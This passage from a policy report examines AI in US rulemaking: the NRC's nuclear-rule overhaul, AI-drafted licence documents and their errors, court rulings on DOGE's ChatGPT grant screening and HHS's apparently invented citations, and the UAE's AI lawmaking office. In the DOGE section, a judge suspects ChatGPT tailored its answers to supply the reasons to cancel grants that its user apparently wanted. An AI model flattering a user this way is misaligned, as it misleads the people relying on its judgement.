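The radiation proposal would remove the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) but keep the numerical dose limits. A nuclear worker may receive up to 5 rem a year and a member of the public 0.1 rem. ALARA requires a plant to reduce doses further below those limits where the cost is reasonable. Suppose each worker replacing a valve would receive 2 rem, and temporary shielding would halve the dose. Both doses are within the limit, so without ALARA the plant could leave out the shielding, which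 it must now put up unless the cost is unreasonable.

ALARA is based on the assumption that any dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. Critics say that the evidence for harm at very low doses is weak, and that plants spend heavily to avoid doses that may do nothing. Defenders answer that small effects are hard to detect, so a lack of clear evidence does not show that low doses are harmless. If the NRC adopts the proposal, it will have to explain why the limits alone provide adequate protection. Doses may rise even though the limits stay the same. The size of any increase will depend on whether plants voluntarily keep their current practices.

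### The first major final rule

On October 22, 2026 the NRC finalised a rule on reactors that DOE or the military had already authorised. It was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order, according to the agency's announcement, reprinted by Newsroom America as *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026). A company can now cite the earlier authorisation, with its analyses and test data, as evidence that the design performs its safety functions. The company must show how the earlier approval satisfies each NRC requirement it is cited for, and address any differences between the demonstration and commercial reactors, such as a different site or new hazards.

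The NRC had proposed the rule on April 2 and received 136 unique comment submissions. Supporters, including the Heritage Foundation and the reactor companies Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, described the usual route to a licence as slow and expensive. Sceptics included the Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy bodies in Oregon and New York. *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that opponents feared the rule would bypass independent civilian oversight, partly because some of the military and DOE data might be classified. They also pointed out that those departments may accept different levels of risk and means of containing radiation.

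In response, the NRC added a subsection stating that applicants must still meet all legal and regulatory requirements, and it added examples of the information they may use. It also said that the rule does not transfer its work to another department or allow it to skip an independent review.

These changes mostly clarified the proposal, since the Act already required the NRC to make its own finding. The final text is weaker than Trump's order, which told the NRC to look only at new risks and not to revisit those that DOE or the military had addressed. The rule instead gives applicants what the NRC calls an "additional means" of demonstrating safety, and NRC reviewers can still question the earlier work. It is harder to predict how often they will do so with an 18-month limit to meet.

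The rule took 203 days from proposal to completion, compared with 458 days for the same stages in the rough calculation for the Transportation Department. The NRC was amending only a few provisions, but the comparison suggests that a short rule can move quickly when the White House wants it, whether or not anyone uses AI to draft it.

### What the NRC finished by the deadline

In March 2026 NRC officials said they were on target to have the rules ready by November 23, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September, Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), compiled from the NRC's website, listed expected completion dates after the deadline for 15 of the 28 rulemakings under the order. The other 13 had actual or expected completion dates before it.

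The 13 earlier rules mostly concern hearings, fees, freedom-of-information requests and other procedural matters. The NRC issued the first of them in November 2025 without asking for public comment, relying on an exception for procedural rules. However, the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025) observed that one of the changes appeared to affect the public interest.

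The most important safety rules are among the 15 later ones. For five major proposals, the table shows the publication date the NRC expected as of March, the actual publication date, and the completion date it expected as of September.

| Subject of the rule | Proposal planned for | Proposal published | Final rule expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microreactors | March 23, 2026 | May 1, 2026 | January 26, 2027 |
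| Security | May 18, 2026 | June 26, 2026 | January 12, 2027 |
| Environmental reviews | April 9, 2026 | July 7, 2026 | February 8, 2027 |
| Radiation protection | April 30, 2026 | July 15, 2026 | February 17, 2027 |
| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | April 20, 2026 | July 16, 2026 | February 26, 2027 |

All five proposals missed the order's nine-month deadline in February and were published about six to thirteen weeks after the dates the NRC had set in March. Nieh told Reuters in September that the overhaul would continue "well into next year".

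The president wants faster rules, but he added a White House review that accounts for some of the time. On September 1, one of the order's proposals had been waiting at OIRA for 46 days, according to a fact sheet from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). A final NRC rule on the use of credit ratings, which has little to do with reactor safety, had been there for 358 days.

The NRC completed a few more measures in the last weeks before the deadline. On November 12 it announced a rule that focuses the advisory committee's reviews on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The agency had listed the rule in its schedules as a "rescission" of the committee's functions, but the committee survives. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reprints the announcement, in which the committee's chairman,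 Greg Halnon, supported the change. The NRC's guidance on using DOE and military authorisations took effect on the day of the deadline. It is voluntary and covers only some of the requirements, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026).

### AI as a reason for the overhaul, and as a possible author

The order's opening names AI among the industries that nuclear energy could power, and the administration wants to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. Murphy lists data centres, electric vehicles and cryptocurrency mining as sources of the growing demand for power. AI's demand for power gives AI companies and their customers political influence that doesn't depend on any AI system producing text or findings.

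It is difficult to say how much of the overhaul depends on AI's demand for power. Congress ordered the Part 53 rules in 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared, so some loosening would have happened anyway. Trump has also tried to cut regulation in many fields unrelated to electricity. AI's demand has probably made the overhaul more urgent and given it more supporters, but the wish for cheaper and faster licensing is much older.

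The available evidence suggests that people wrote the rules. The order told the NRC to create a team of at least 20 officials to draft them. The NRC could also draw on much earlier work. For example, its proposal on low-level waste has a docket number from 2011. *How We Are Using AI*, the agency's public list of its AI uses, includes no tool for writing regulations and says that AI does not replace "professional judgment or legal interpretation".

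The NRC could still have had some help from AI. One of the four entries on the list is a trial of ChatGPT and Gemini for "drafting, summarizing, and organizing non-sensitive information", and an official in that trial could have used a chatbot for part of a preamble. The list may also be incomplete. The NRC last reviewed it in January 2026, before publishing most of the proposals, and the housing department's inventory left out SweetREX.

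### The Everstar demonstration

AI has gone further in preparing licence applications. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian, an AI tool made by Everstar, had converted a DOE safety analysis into part of an NRC licence application. The tool generated the 208-page document in about one day. DOE said a team would typically need four to six weeks. Microsoft and the Idaho and Argonne national laboratories took part in the project.

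The reactor was a generic high-temperature gas reactor, a hypothetical design that the National Reactor Innovation Center at Idaho uses for studies. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), Gordian received three safety analyses written by experts: a preliminary one for that reactor, one for the whole Idaho site, and one for a facility where developers will test microreactors. The tool could also search federal regulations and the NRC's document database.

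Gordian uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a set of documents and gives them to an LLM to write from. Working from these sources reduces hallucination. Experts also wrote instructions for each step that limited the model to claims it could cite, listed what each section must contain, and matched DOE's requirements to the NRC's. Gordian produced chapter 5 of an application.

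An expert who reviewed the chapter called it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version to be revised. The tool flagged a lot of information that was missing from its sources or inconsistent between them, because a preliminary safety analysis is incomplete by nature. A DOE spokesperson attributed the gaps in the output to the inputs, and said that human reviewers might miss some of these problems through several rounds of review. If that is right, the tool would be useful to applicants, who could fill the gaps before the NRC asked about them.

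The spokesperson acknowledged that Gordian sometimes had trouble telling a safety limit from an operating range, which is a more serious weakness than a gap. For example, a reactor might normally run with its coolant between two temperatures, while the safety limit is a higher temperature that it must never exceed. If a document gives the wrong temperature as the limit, the number and its citation still look ordinary. This problem is hard to reconcile with DOE's announcement, which had described the output as "computed and verified, not inferred".

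The comparison of one day with four to six weeks also overstates the time the tool saves. DOE compared Gordian's time with its own estimate of typical practice, and did not have a second team write the same chapter. The one day covers only generating the document, but experts also had to prepare the instructions and check the result. They could reuse the instructions for the next application, so the time saved should grow with practice. Even if the full saving is real, it comes before the NRC starts its review. Writing a chapter faster does not shorten an 18-month review, though writing a more complete one might.

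The October rule makes this kind of tool more useful. A company that relies on a DOE authorisation must now explain how it satisfies the NRC's requirements, which is the conversion Gordian attempted. DOE plans a pilot with approved safety documents from real projects and has sought a working group with the NRC on AI-assisted licensing. If these go well, AI may write much of the paperwork that the new rules require, even though people wrote the rules.

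### The Idaho evaluations

Idaho National Laboratory has published a more detailed test of a different tool. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, used Microsoft software built for permit applications, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write the chapter of a preliminary safety analysis that gives a general description of the plant and its safety case. The team assumed the generic gas reactor would sit inside the laboratory's microreactor test facility, and gave the software design descriptions, engineering calculations and industry guidelines. They then evaluated it in three ways.

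First, they gave the Microsoft tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT running GPT-5.2 the same prompt for one section, on the plant's major structures. They scored the results from 1 to 5 on four measures.

| Measure | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
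| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

The Microsoft tool nearly doubled one safety limit. The design document limits leakage from the containment building, which would hold in radioactive material after an accident, to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a given pressure. ChatGPT and Claude both reported this correctly. The Microsoft tool gave 10,500, a figure that appeared in none of the source documents.

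The team varied the settings that control which passages the software retrieves. When they lowered the relevance threshold to 20 percent, the model added features that many nuclear plants have but that the documents for this one did not clearly support. Very long passages made it repeat itself. The team mostly generated one sample per setting, and an LLM's output varies between runs, so the details may differ if the test is repeated. But the test suggests that someone who adjusts a technical setting can make a safety document less reliable without knowing it.

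Finally, nuclear safety analysts reviewed the whole chapter from the Microsoft tool. It described emergency cooling systems and a boric acid control system that belong to other kinds of reactor. It also gave a power of 600 megawatts, though the test facility can host reactors of no more than 20 megawatts. Some passages were left over from the prompts or from exchanges between the software's AI agents, and some were in the first person. The analysts still thought the draft would save about half the time needed to write the document by hand.

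That 50 percent is the analysts' estimate, as nobody timed them while they corrected the chapter. The plan for the test, *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026), had given a similar figure, stating that the laboratory's digital approach could cut both the writing of documents and the regulator's review by "as much as 50%". DOE repeated this projection in its Everstar announcement as the finding of "a recent study". The test supplied no evidence about review times. The plan had called for a comparison with a safety analysis that DOE had already approved, and for a mock review by DOE staff. The comparison did not take place because the approved document used a different template, and the published results do not include a mock review.

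The errors are weaker evidence about AI in general than they seem. The laboratory used GPT-4o, released in May 2024, because the government's secure cloud service did not yet offer anything newer. The people who wrote the prompts were not nuclear safety specialists, and the software could not read tables or images in the source documents. Claude's perfect score suggests that a newer model would have avoided many of the mistakes, although the team scored it on only one section. Delays in approving newer models may also keep agencies and laboratories that handle sensitive material using tools that are a generation or two old.

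### AI inside the NRC

Two systems on the NRC's list of AI uses are already in operation. SimplifAI retrieves and generates text for licensing and oversight, and Microsoft's Copilot handles routine administrative work. The agency says SimplifAI also helps preserve institutional knowledge as staff leave.

In June 2026 Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer and deputy chief AI officer, said that AI was cutting months off licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). Reviews have become faster. The NRC scheduled 27 months for the reactor company TerraPower's construction permit and took 18, and two later permits were on course to take 18.5 and 17 months. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) links the improvement to "mundane but important practices like disciplined project management and clear communication",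 and to lessons from earlier reviews.

A reviewer who can use AI to find every earlier NRC decision on a type of valve in a minute will save time. But AI arrived together with better management, strong political pressure and more experience with new designs, so a shorter review does not show how much AI contributed. The NRC could measure this by recording the hours its staff spend on similar parts of an application with and without the AI tools. The potential saving is large, since the review of an earlier application from the company NuScale took more than 250,000 staff hours and involved about two million pages.

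The NRC is losing the people who would check what AI produces. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a Senate hearing in May that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks", and that interns and fellows would replace them.

### The AI Now Institute's objection

*Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects both to weakening nuclear safety rules so that data centres can have power sooner and to using generative AI to write licensing documents. It argues that engineers often discover how a reactor could fail while writing the safety analysis, and may miss it if they treat the document as paperwork to speed up. This resembles Bridget Dooling's warning about rules. Even a small LLM error can also have serious consequences in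 a nuclear plant.

DOE responds that people remain in charge, describing its approach as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". Gordian worked from safety analyses that engineers had already written, and the NRC then does its own review of whatever the applicant submits. Human authors also make mistakes, and an AI tool that finds inconsistencies might catch some of them.

This answer is convincing for converting a document from one format to another, where a reviewer can compare each number with its source. It is less convincing for new analysis. If an engineer asks an LLM to list the ways a novel cooling system could fail, the reviewer has no earlier document to check the list against and has to notice what is missing. The Idaho test offers some support to each side. The analysts caught the wrong reactor systems and the impossible power figure, but any specialist would spot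 those errors. A leak rate of 10,500 instead of 5,500 looks reasonable unless the reviewer checks the design document.

Nobody has published a test of how many such errors reviewers miss. One could insert known mistakes into AI-drafted and human-written chapters, give both to NRC reviewers under normal time pressure, and compare how many they miss. Until then, the claim that experts will catch the errors rests mainly on how many experts the NRC and the applicants still have and how much time those experts get.

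## Two court rulings against agencies that relied on AI

In 2026, American judges ruled against the government in two cases over official decisions that relied on AI. In the first, DOGE staff had used ChatGPT to justify cancelling humanities grants. In the second, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had set conditions on grants for preventing teenage pregnancy and supported them with studies that apparently do not exist. Neither judge ruled that an agency may not use AI. The cases did not involve dangerous technologies, but a judge reviewing a reactor or pipeline rule would apply much of the same law.

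### How DOGE staff used ChatGPT on humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) funds research, archives and museums. In early April 2025, DOGE terminated more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several writers sued. McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, reconstructed the events from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

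President Trump had ordered agencies to end funding for "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). NEH staff therefore rated each Biden-era grant's connection to DEI and related subjects as low, medium, high or "not applicable". Two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality" and listed some of the results as "Craziest Grants".

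Fox used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated "not applicable". He gave it each grant's short description from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and explain in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

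ChatGPT answered yes for a scholarly edition of ancient Roman laws, the repair of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, recordings of Boston Pops concerts and a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them. This is plausible because the question in the prompt was whether a project related to diversity "at all", and almost anything about people or their history does.

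Fox copied the answers into the final lists in a column headed "DEI Rationale". NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know ChatGPT had written them. On April 1 he asked DOGE to spare the grants whose rationale showed no real link to DEI, but conceded, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Fox then sent the termination letters from an email account outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

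ChatGPT probably affected the stated reasons for the cancellations more than the outcome, since most of the grants would probably have been cancelled even if it had answered no. On the day he first met NEH's leaders, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 Biden-era grants with money left to recover, and McDonald testified that the aim was "a clean slate". DOGE eventually put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40.

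### What the humanities ruling decided

McMahon found that DOGE had no authority to terminate the grants. Congress gave power over NEH grants to the agency's chairperson, who must normally hear from a council of 26 private citizens before awarding one. It gave DOGE no such power, and an executive order could not do so. The government argued that McDonald had made the final decision. McMahon called his name on the letters a "fig leaf", citing McDonald's own email and his inability to explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others.

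McMahon also held that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. When the government pays private people to express their own ideas, the First Amendment forbids it to withdraw the money because it dislikes their viewpoint, although the government may still choose its own message and Congress may decide what to fund. DOGE had cancelled 1,057 grants solely because it associated them with DEI, including one for a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust.

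The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in the classifications. McMahon answered that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results. The government could not identify one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. She compared the government's argument to that of a lawyer who files an AI-written brief full of invented cases and then blames the AI.

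McMahon did not decide whether the terminations were arbitrary and capricious. Recent Supreme Court orders had left unclear whether her court could hear such claims about cancelled grants, and the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds. Her ruling therefore sets no standard for how carefully an official must check an AI's output. The government would almost certainly have lost even if Fox had read every description himself, because DOGE would still have lacked authority and punished a viewpoint.

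ChatGPT made the case easier to prove because Fox's spreadsheets held a written reason for each grant, and McDonald rejected several of those reasons under oath. An official who skimmed a thousand grant descriptions might have left no record of his reasoning. McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026).

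### The missing studies on teenage pregnancy

Since 2010 Congress has paid for local programmes that reduce teenage pregnancy. Three-quarters of the grant money must go to copying programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and the rest to testing new ones. On June 23, 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) invited applications for new grants in two notices. Applicants would have to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which HHS defined as the ability to understand how the body works when healthy. Three days later HHS began cancelling 53 of the 67 existing grants, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026). Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex education group sued.

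In August, Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on the plaintiffs' request for a temporary order in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). He observed that some of the studies HHS cited on body literacy appeared not to exist or not to support the claims attached to them, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The plaintiffs filed a declaration reporting that five of the seven cited articles could not be found as cited. Two of the five seemed to be invented, and the other three had titles resembling those of real articles in different journals.

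Cooper did not find that HHS had used AI, and HHS did not respond when the Washington Post asked for comment, according to HealthDay (2026). An LLM is still the most likely explanation, because a careless person might cite the wrong journal for an article but would seldom make up a whole article by accident.

The missing studies take up one passage in a 61-page opinion. Cooper found the policy "likely arbitrary and capricious" mainly for other reasons:

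- HHS prohibited content that "normalizes" sexual activity among minors but never defined the term, so grantees had to guess what to remove.
- The plaintiffs submitted evidence that abstinence-only teaching generally fails to reduce teenage pregnancy. HHS had not addressed this problem in its notices and did not rebut the evidence in court.
- Congress had set aside a separate $35 million for abstinence education, which suggests that it did not want to confine the main programme to the same approach.
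- HHS dropped its expert review of which programmes work and cut the length of projects from five years to two, without acknowledging that it was changing course.

In court, the government's lawyer said that not all teaching had to address abstinence or body literacy. Cooper refused to rely on this because HHS had not said it in the notices. The Supreme Court had treated the car industry's lawyers the same way in the airbag case.

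Real citations would probably not have saved the policy. HHS acknowledged a "near absence" of body literacy standards nationwide, and the plaintiffs' evidence indicated that no existing pregnancy prevention programme centred on the idea, which would leave no proven programme to copy.

### What the injunction leaves undecided

Cooper issued a preliminary injunction, which suspends a policy while the lawsuit continues. The plaintiffs had to show that they would probably win, that they would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair, and that fairness and the public interest favoured them. Cooper warned that his conclusions were tentative because he had not yet seen the full administrative record. He did not decide whether the policy violates the First Amendment or the statute behind the grants.

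In his *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Cooper barred HHS from carrying out the policy until he makes a final ruling. The government can appeal the order, but he refused to suspend it during an appeal. Cooper and McMahon are district judges, whose decisions do not bind other judges, so a court reviewing an AI-assisted safety rule could reason differently.

The injunction did not restore the cancelled grants. Cooper was unsure whether he had the power to reinstate them, because a grant agreement may count as a contract and a different court handles most contract claims against the government. The Planned Parenthood affiliate had already begun to lay off staff. A court can therefore find a policy probably unlawful and still leave much of the damage in place for months.

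HHS had already lost a similar case in October 2025, when another judge struck down an earlier notice that contained several of the same restrictions, partly because HHS had given no reasoned explanation for them. HHS put the same restrictions into the 2026 notices anyway. An agency that drafts with AI could try again sooner after each defeat, while its opponents would still need time and money for every new lawsuit.

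### A safety rule with an invented study

Suppose the Transportation Department uses an LLM to draft a rule that lets operators inspect a type of gas pipeline every ten years instead of every five. The preamble cites an engineering study as evidence that the longer interval caused no additional leaks, but the study does not exist.

The public would have a better chance of catching this than it had with the HHS notices, because a pipeline rule would normally go through notice and comment, while the APA exempts grants. An engineer at a safety group might search for the study and tell the department it cannot be found. The department could then withdraw the claim or look for real evidence before issuing the final rule.

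If the final rule still cited the study, the result in court would depend on how much the rule relied on it. If the department had no other evidence for the ten-year interval, a judge would probably set the rule aside for lacking a factual basis. If the department also cited five real studies with the same finding, the judge might treat the false citation as harmless, because the APA requires courts to consider whether an error made any difference. Judges also sometimes leave a flawed rule in force while the agency corrects its explanation, so pipelines might go longer without inspection even after the challengers had won.

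The rule's legal defect is the missing evidence, so the rule would be just as weak if an engineer had invented the study. If an LLM had written every word of the preamble but engineers had confirmed each source and agreed with the reasoning, the evidence would be sound. AI matters because it can produce large amounts of convincing false evidence.

A citation to a study that doesn't exist is also one of the easier errors to find, since anyone can search for the title. It takes more work to discover that a real, 80-page study tested newer pipes than the ones the rule covers. As LLMs invent fewer sources, more of the remaining errors will probably be of this second kind, and a judge without engineering training is unlikely to notice them unless a challenger points them out.

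The Center for Progressive Reform's *AI as 'Arbitrary' Intelligence* raises a problem that accurate citations would not solve. Observers often cannot tell how an AI model reached its answer, and the model's own explanation may not describe the real process. A judge deciding whether an agency reasoned sensibly may then have nothing reliable to examine. The article cites an Arkansas algorithm that reduced an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems".

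This objection is strong when an agency relies on the model's own judgement. If the department used a model to predict which pipes would leak and could not explain or test the predictions, a court would have good reason to reject them. The objection is weaker when a model only helps with drafting, because a judge can compare the published reasons with the evidence. McMahon did not need to know how ChatGPT worked to see that its reasons for flagging a Roman law project made no sense. Human officials do not always reveal their real reasons either, and courts have long had to judge their decisions mainly by the reasons they wrote down.

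### Handing the decision to an outsider

A challenger might argue instead that the department unlawfully let Gemini decide. The leading case on giving decisions to outsiders is *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004). The Federal Communications Commission had to decide which parts of their networks the large telephone companies must share with competitors, and it left some of those decisions to state regulators. The federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency's leaders may normally delegate decisions to their own staff, but not to an outside body unless Congress has authorised it. One reason was that voters and Congress cannot easily tell whom to blame when an outsider decides.

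The court allowed agencies to get facts and advice from outsiders, but not to approve an outsider's decision automatically and call it advice. On that reasoning, the department could ask Gemini to list possible inspection intervals, but if an official adopted its choice without considering it, the decision would be open to legal challenge.

The 2004 case, however, concerned state governments, which make decisions in their own right. The department would say that Gemini is a tool, like a calculator or a word processor, and that using a tool is not delegation. McMahon's ruling gives this argument some unintended support. She held the government responsible for ChatGPT's answers because she saw no distinction between ChatGPT and the government. If a model's output is the government's own, it is harder to claim that the government delegated the decision to someone else.

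Her treatment of McDonald supports the opposite conclusion, because she looked past his name on the letters and asked who had actually made the decision. An official who signs a Gemini draft without reading it has done little more than McDonald did. But McDonald had admitted in writing that the decision was not his, and DOGE staff testified that they had overruled him. A transport official could say that he had read the draft and agreed with it, and few challengers could disprove it.

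### Why courts may never see the problem

A challenger first has to know that the agency used AI. In a forthcoming paper, Dooling argues that this is often impossible because AI-written text can pass as human writing and agencies do not acknowledge using AI for specific rules (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). She accepts that AI can legitimately help with rulemaking but thinks people should make the policy decisions. She doubts that current law can enforce that distinction if nobody can tell whether a person or AI wrote the text.

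The humanities case illustrates her point. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete administrative record, and none mentioned ChatGPT. McMahon ordered it to produce the rest, and it handed over about 3,700 more. The plaintiffs learned how Fox had selected grants only after that. In the pregnancy case, the bad citations were the evidence of AI use. If the LLM had cited real articles, the plaintiffs would probably never have suspected that AI was involved.

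Courts also apply a presumption of regularity, which means they assume officials did their jobs properly unless clear evidence shows otherwise. A judge usually accepts the agency's word that its record is complete and does not let challengers question officials about how they reached a decision. The presumption saves courts from investigating every rule and keeps officials from spending time in depositions. Dooling thinks it was acceptable while people could reasonably assume that agencies controlled how their rules were written. Contractors had already weakened that assumption, and in her view AI "undermines it completely".

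"Completely" may be too strong, because officials still choose which rules to pursue, and many probably read the drafts they sign. But the presumption is hard to overcome in the cases that worry her. McMahon demanded more documents because the first 27 did not show how anyone had selected the grants. A Gemini draft would come with pages of orderly reasons, so a judge would see no gap and have little reason to look further.

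Even a challenger who knows about the AI needs standing, which means a personal injury that the government caused and a court can remedy. The grantees in both cases had lost money. Someone living beside the hypothetical pipeline might qualify because of the added danger, but a citizen who merely objects to AI-written rules would not. Early in the humanities case, McMahon dismissed claims about staff cuts and closed programmes partly because the plaintiffs lacked standing. The White House's 2025 "MAHA Report" on children's health cited several studies that the Washington Post found did not exist, as HealthDay recounts. Nobody could easily have sued over the report, because it imposed no rule and withdrew no grant.

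Courts are also much less willing to review a decision not to act. They apply the usual test when an agency repeals a rule, but since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) they have presumed that they cannot review a refusal to enforce one. They can review an agency's rejection of a petition for a new rule, but they do so very deferentially. If an LLM advised the department that a planned rule on shut-off valves was not worth its cost, the department could quietly stop work on it. The department might publish no explanation that could be checked for invented studies, and people outside it might never learn that it had asked an LLM.

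### Proposals for disclosure

In 2023 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that gives agencies nonbinding advice on procedure, recommended that agencies disclose whether and how they use algorithmic tools to review existing rules. Ascher's proposal that reviewers should see the prompts would go further, and Fox's prompt shows how useful such evidence can be.

The law may already require agencies to disclose some of their AI use to courts. When McMahon ordered the government to complete its record, she defined it as everything "directly or indirectly considered by agency decisionmakers". Prompts and answers that influenced a decision seem to fit that definition. But agencies normally leave internal drafts out of the record, and they would argue that a model's draft is no different from a junior lawyer's. The Transportation Department also has a policy of deleting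 most prompts after seven days, which would defeat many requests because the prompts would no longer exist.

A general label saying that AI helped write a rule would be of little use, since it might soon appear on nearly every rule. Readers would learn more if the agency stated whether AI had selected the evidence, summarised the studies or sorted the public comments, and if it kept the prompts until the deadline for lawsuits had passed. Agencies have reasons to resist, because opponents could attack any prompt they disclose, and staff might avoid useful tools or use them secretly.

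Agencies could avoid much of this dispute by putting a copy of every study they cite in the public file before asking for comments. Staff would have to find each study first, so they would discover any that an LLM or a person had invented. The requirement would cost little, but it would not show whether the official who signed the rule had read it.

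## Governments that gave AI a formal role: the United Arab Emirates and Albania

In the American cases, comment periods, White House reviews and lawsuits limited what AI could change. AI might change much more under a government with fewer such checks, if the technology is good enough. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Albania, which have both given AI an official role, offer a partial test. The UAE is building a system to draft and monitor its laws, and very few people there can block a law that the rulers want. Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister, but the country has an elected parliament, a vocal opposition and a constitutional court.

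### The Regulatory Intelligence Office

In April 2025 the UAE Cabinet set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office within its General Secretariat. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the office was to build a database linking federal law and the laws of the seven emirates to court rulings, government procedures and public services. AI would search the database for gaps and contradictions, follow new legislation abroad, track the daily effect of laws on people and the economy, and regularly suggest amendments. The Cabinet expected lawmaking to become up to 70 percent faster.

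If several countries tightened their rules on cargo drones after a series of crashes, the system could detect the change, identify the Emirati laws that cover drones and draft an amendment for officials to review. Once the amendment was in force, the system would use licensing and accident data to check whether it was working.

*The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (UAE Legislation, 2025) describes a session where the secretariat gave more detail to over 120 officials. The secretariat hoped to shorten the legislative cycle "from months to weeks" and to simulate a law's effects in advance. It also planned direct links to government databases so that the state could enforce new rules immediately. Immediate enforcement may be riskier than faster drafting, because if a faulty drone rule went straight into the licensing software, lawful operators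 could lose their permits the same day. In the United States, the usual 30-day wait before a new rule takes effect gives people some time to notice a mistake.

The secretariat said that human legislators would still approve and issue every law. It repeated the promise in a white paper written with the consultancy PwC and the technology company Presight and launched in Davos in January 2026. Under the paper's framework, people make the decisions "at every critical point from data to decision", according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* notes that the paper also prioritizes clear, coherent legislation over "faster law", although speed had been the most prominent promise in 2025.

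### Who approves a law in the UAE

The Cabinet prepares a bill and sends it to the Federal National Council (FNC), an assembly that can approve, amend or reject it. The rulers of the emirates appoint half of the FNC's members. The bill then goes to the president and to the Supreme Council, which consists of the seven rulers. The FNC can delay a law but not stop it, because the president can still issue a rejected bill as law once the Supreme Council has ratified it (UAE Government, *Issuing federal laws and decrees*).

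The president and the Cabinet can also act faster by issuing a decree-law if an urgent need arises while the Supreme Council is in recess. They must submit it to the Supreme Council within a week, but they only have to notify the FNC.

The Supreme Council has a real veto, but its most powerful members also run the government. Important decisions need five of the seven votes, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai. The ruler of Abu Dhabi is the president, and the ruler of Dubai is the prime minister, whose Cabinet ordered the AI system.

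Courts in the United Arab Emirates have a narrower role than those in the United States. Under the constitution, translated in Constitute Project's *United Arab Emirates 1971 (rev. 2009)* (1971), an emirate can challenge a federal law before the Federal Supreme Court, and a judge hearing a case can refer a law to that court. A company that objects to a law would have to persuade a judge to refer it, but the company can sue the federal government over an administrative decision.

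This makes the promise of human approval weaker than it sounds. A legal specialist in the secretariat can correct an AI draft but can hardly refuse a law the Cabinet wants. A US federal judge can refuse because judges do not work for the president.

### What the system has produced

The white paper, the office's main public product so far, contains a glossary and a plan for a "digital twin", a live model of all the country's laws and how they operate. In January 2026 the Cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, said that the government was still developing the system (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). She said the same in November, when she hoped to give government bodies, legislators and legal specialists access in 2027 (Al Bayan, *مريم الحمادي*, 2026). The government does not appear to have used the system for any law yet, and the 70 percent figure is still a target.

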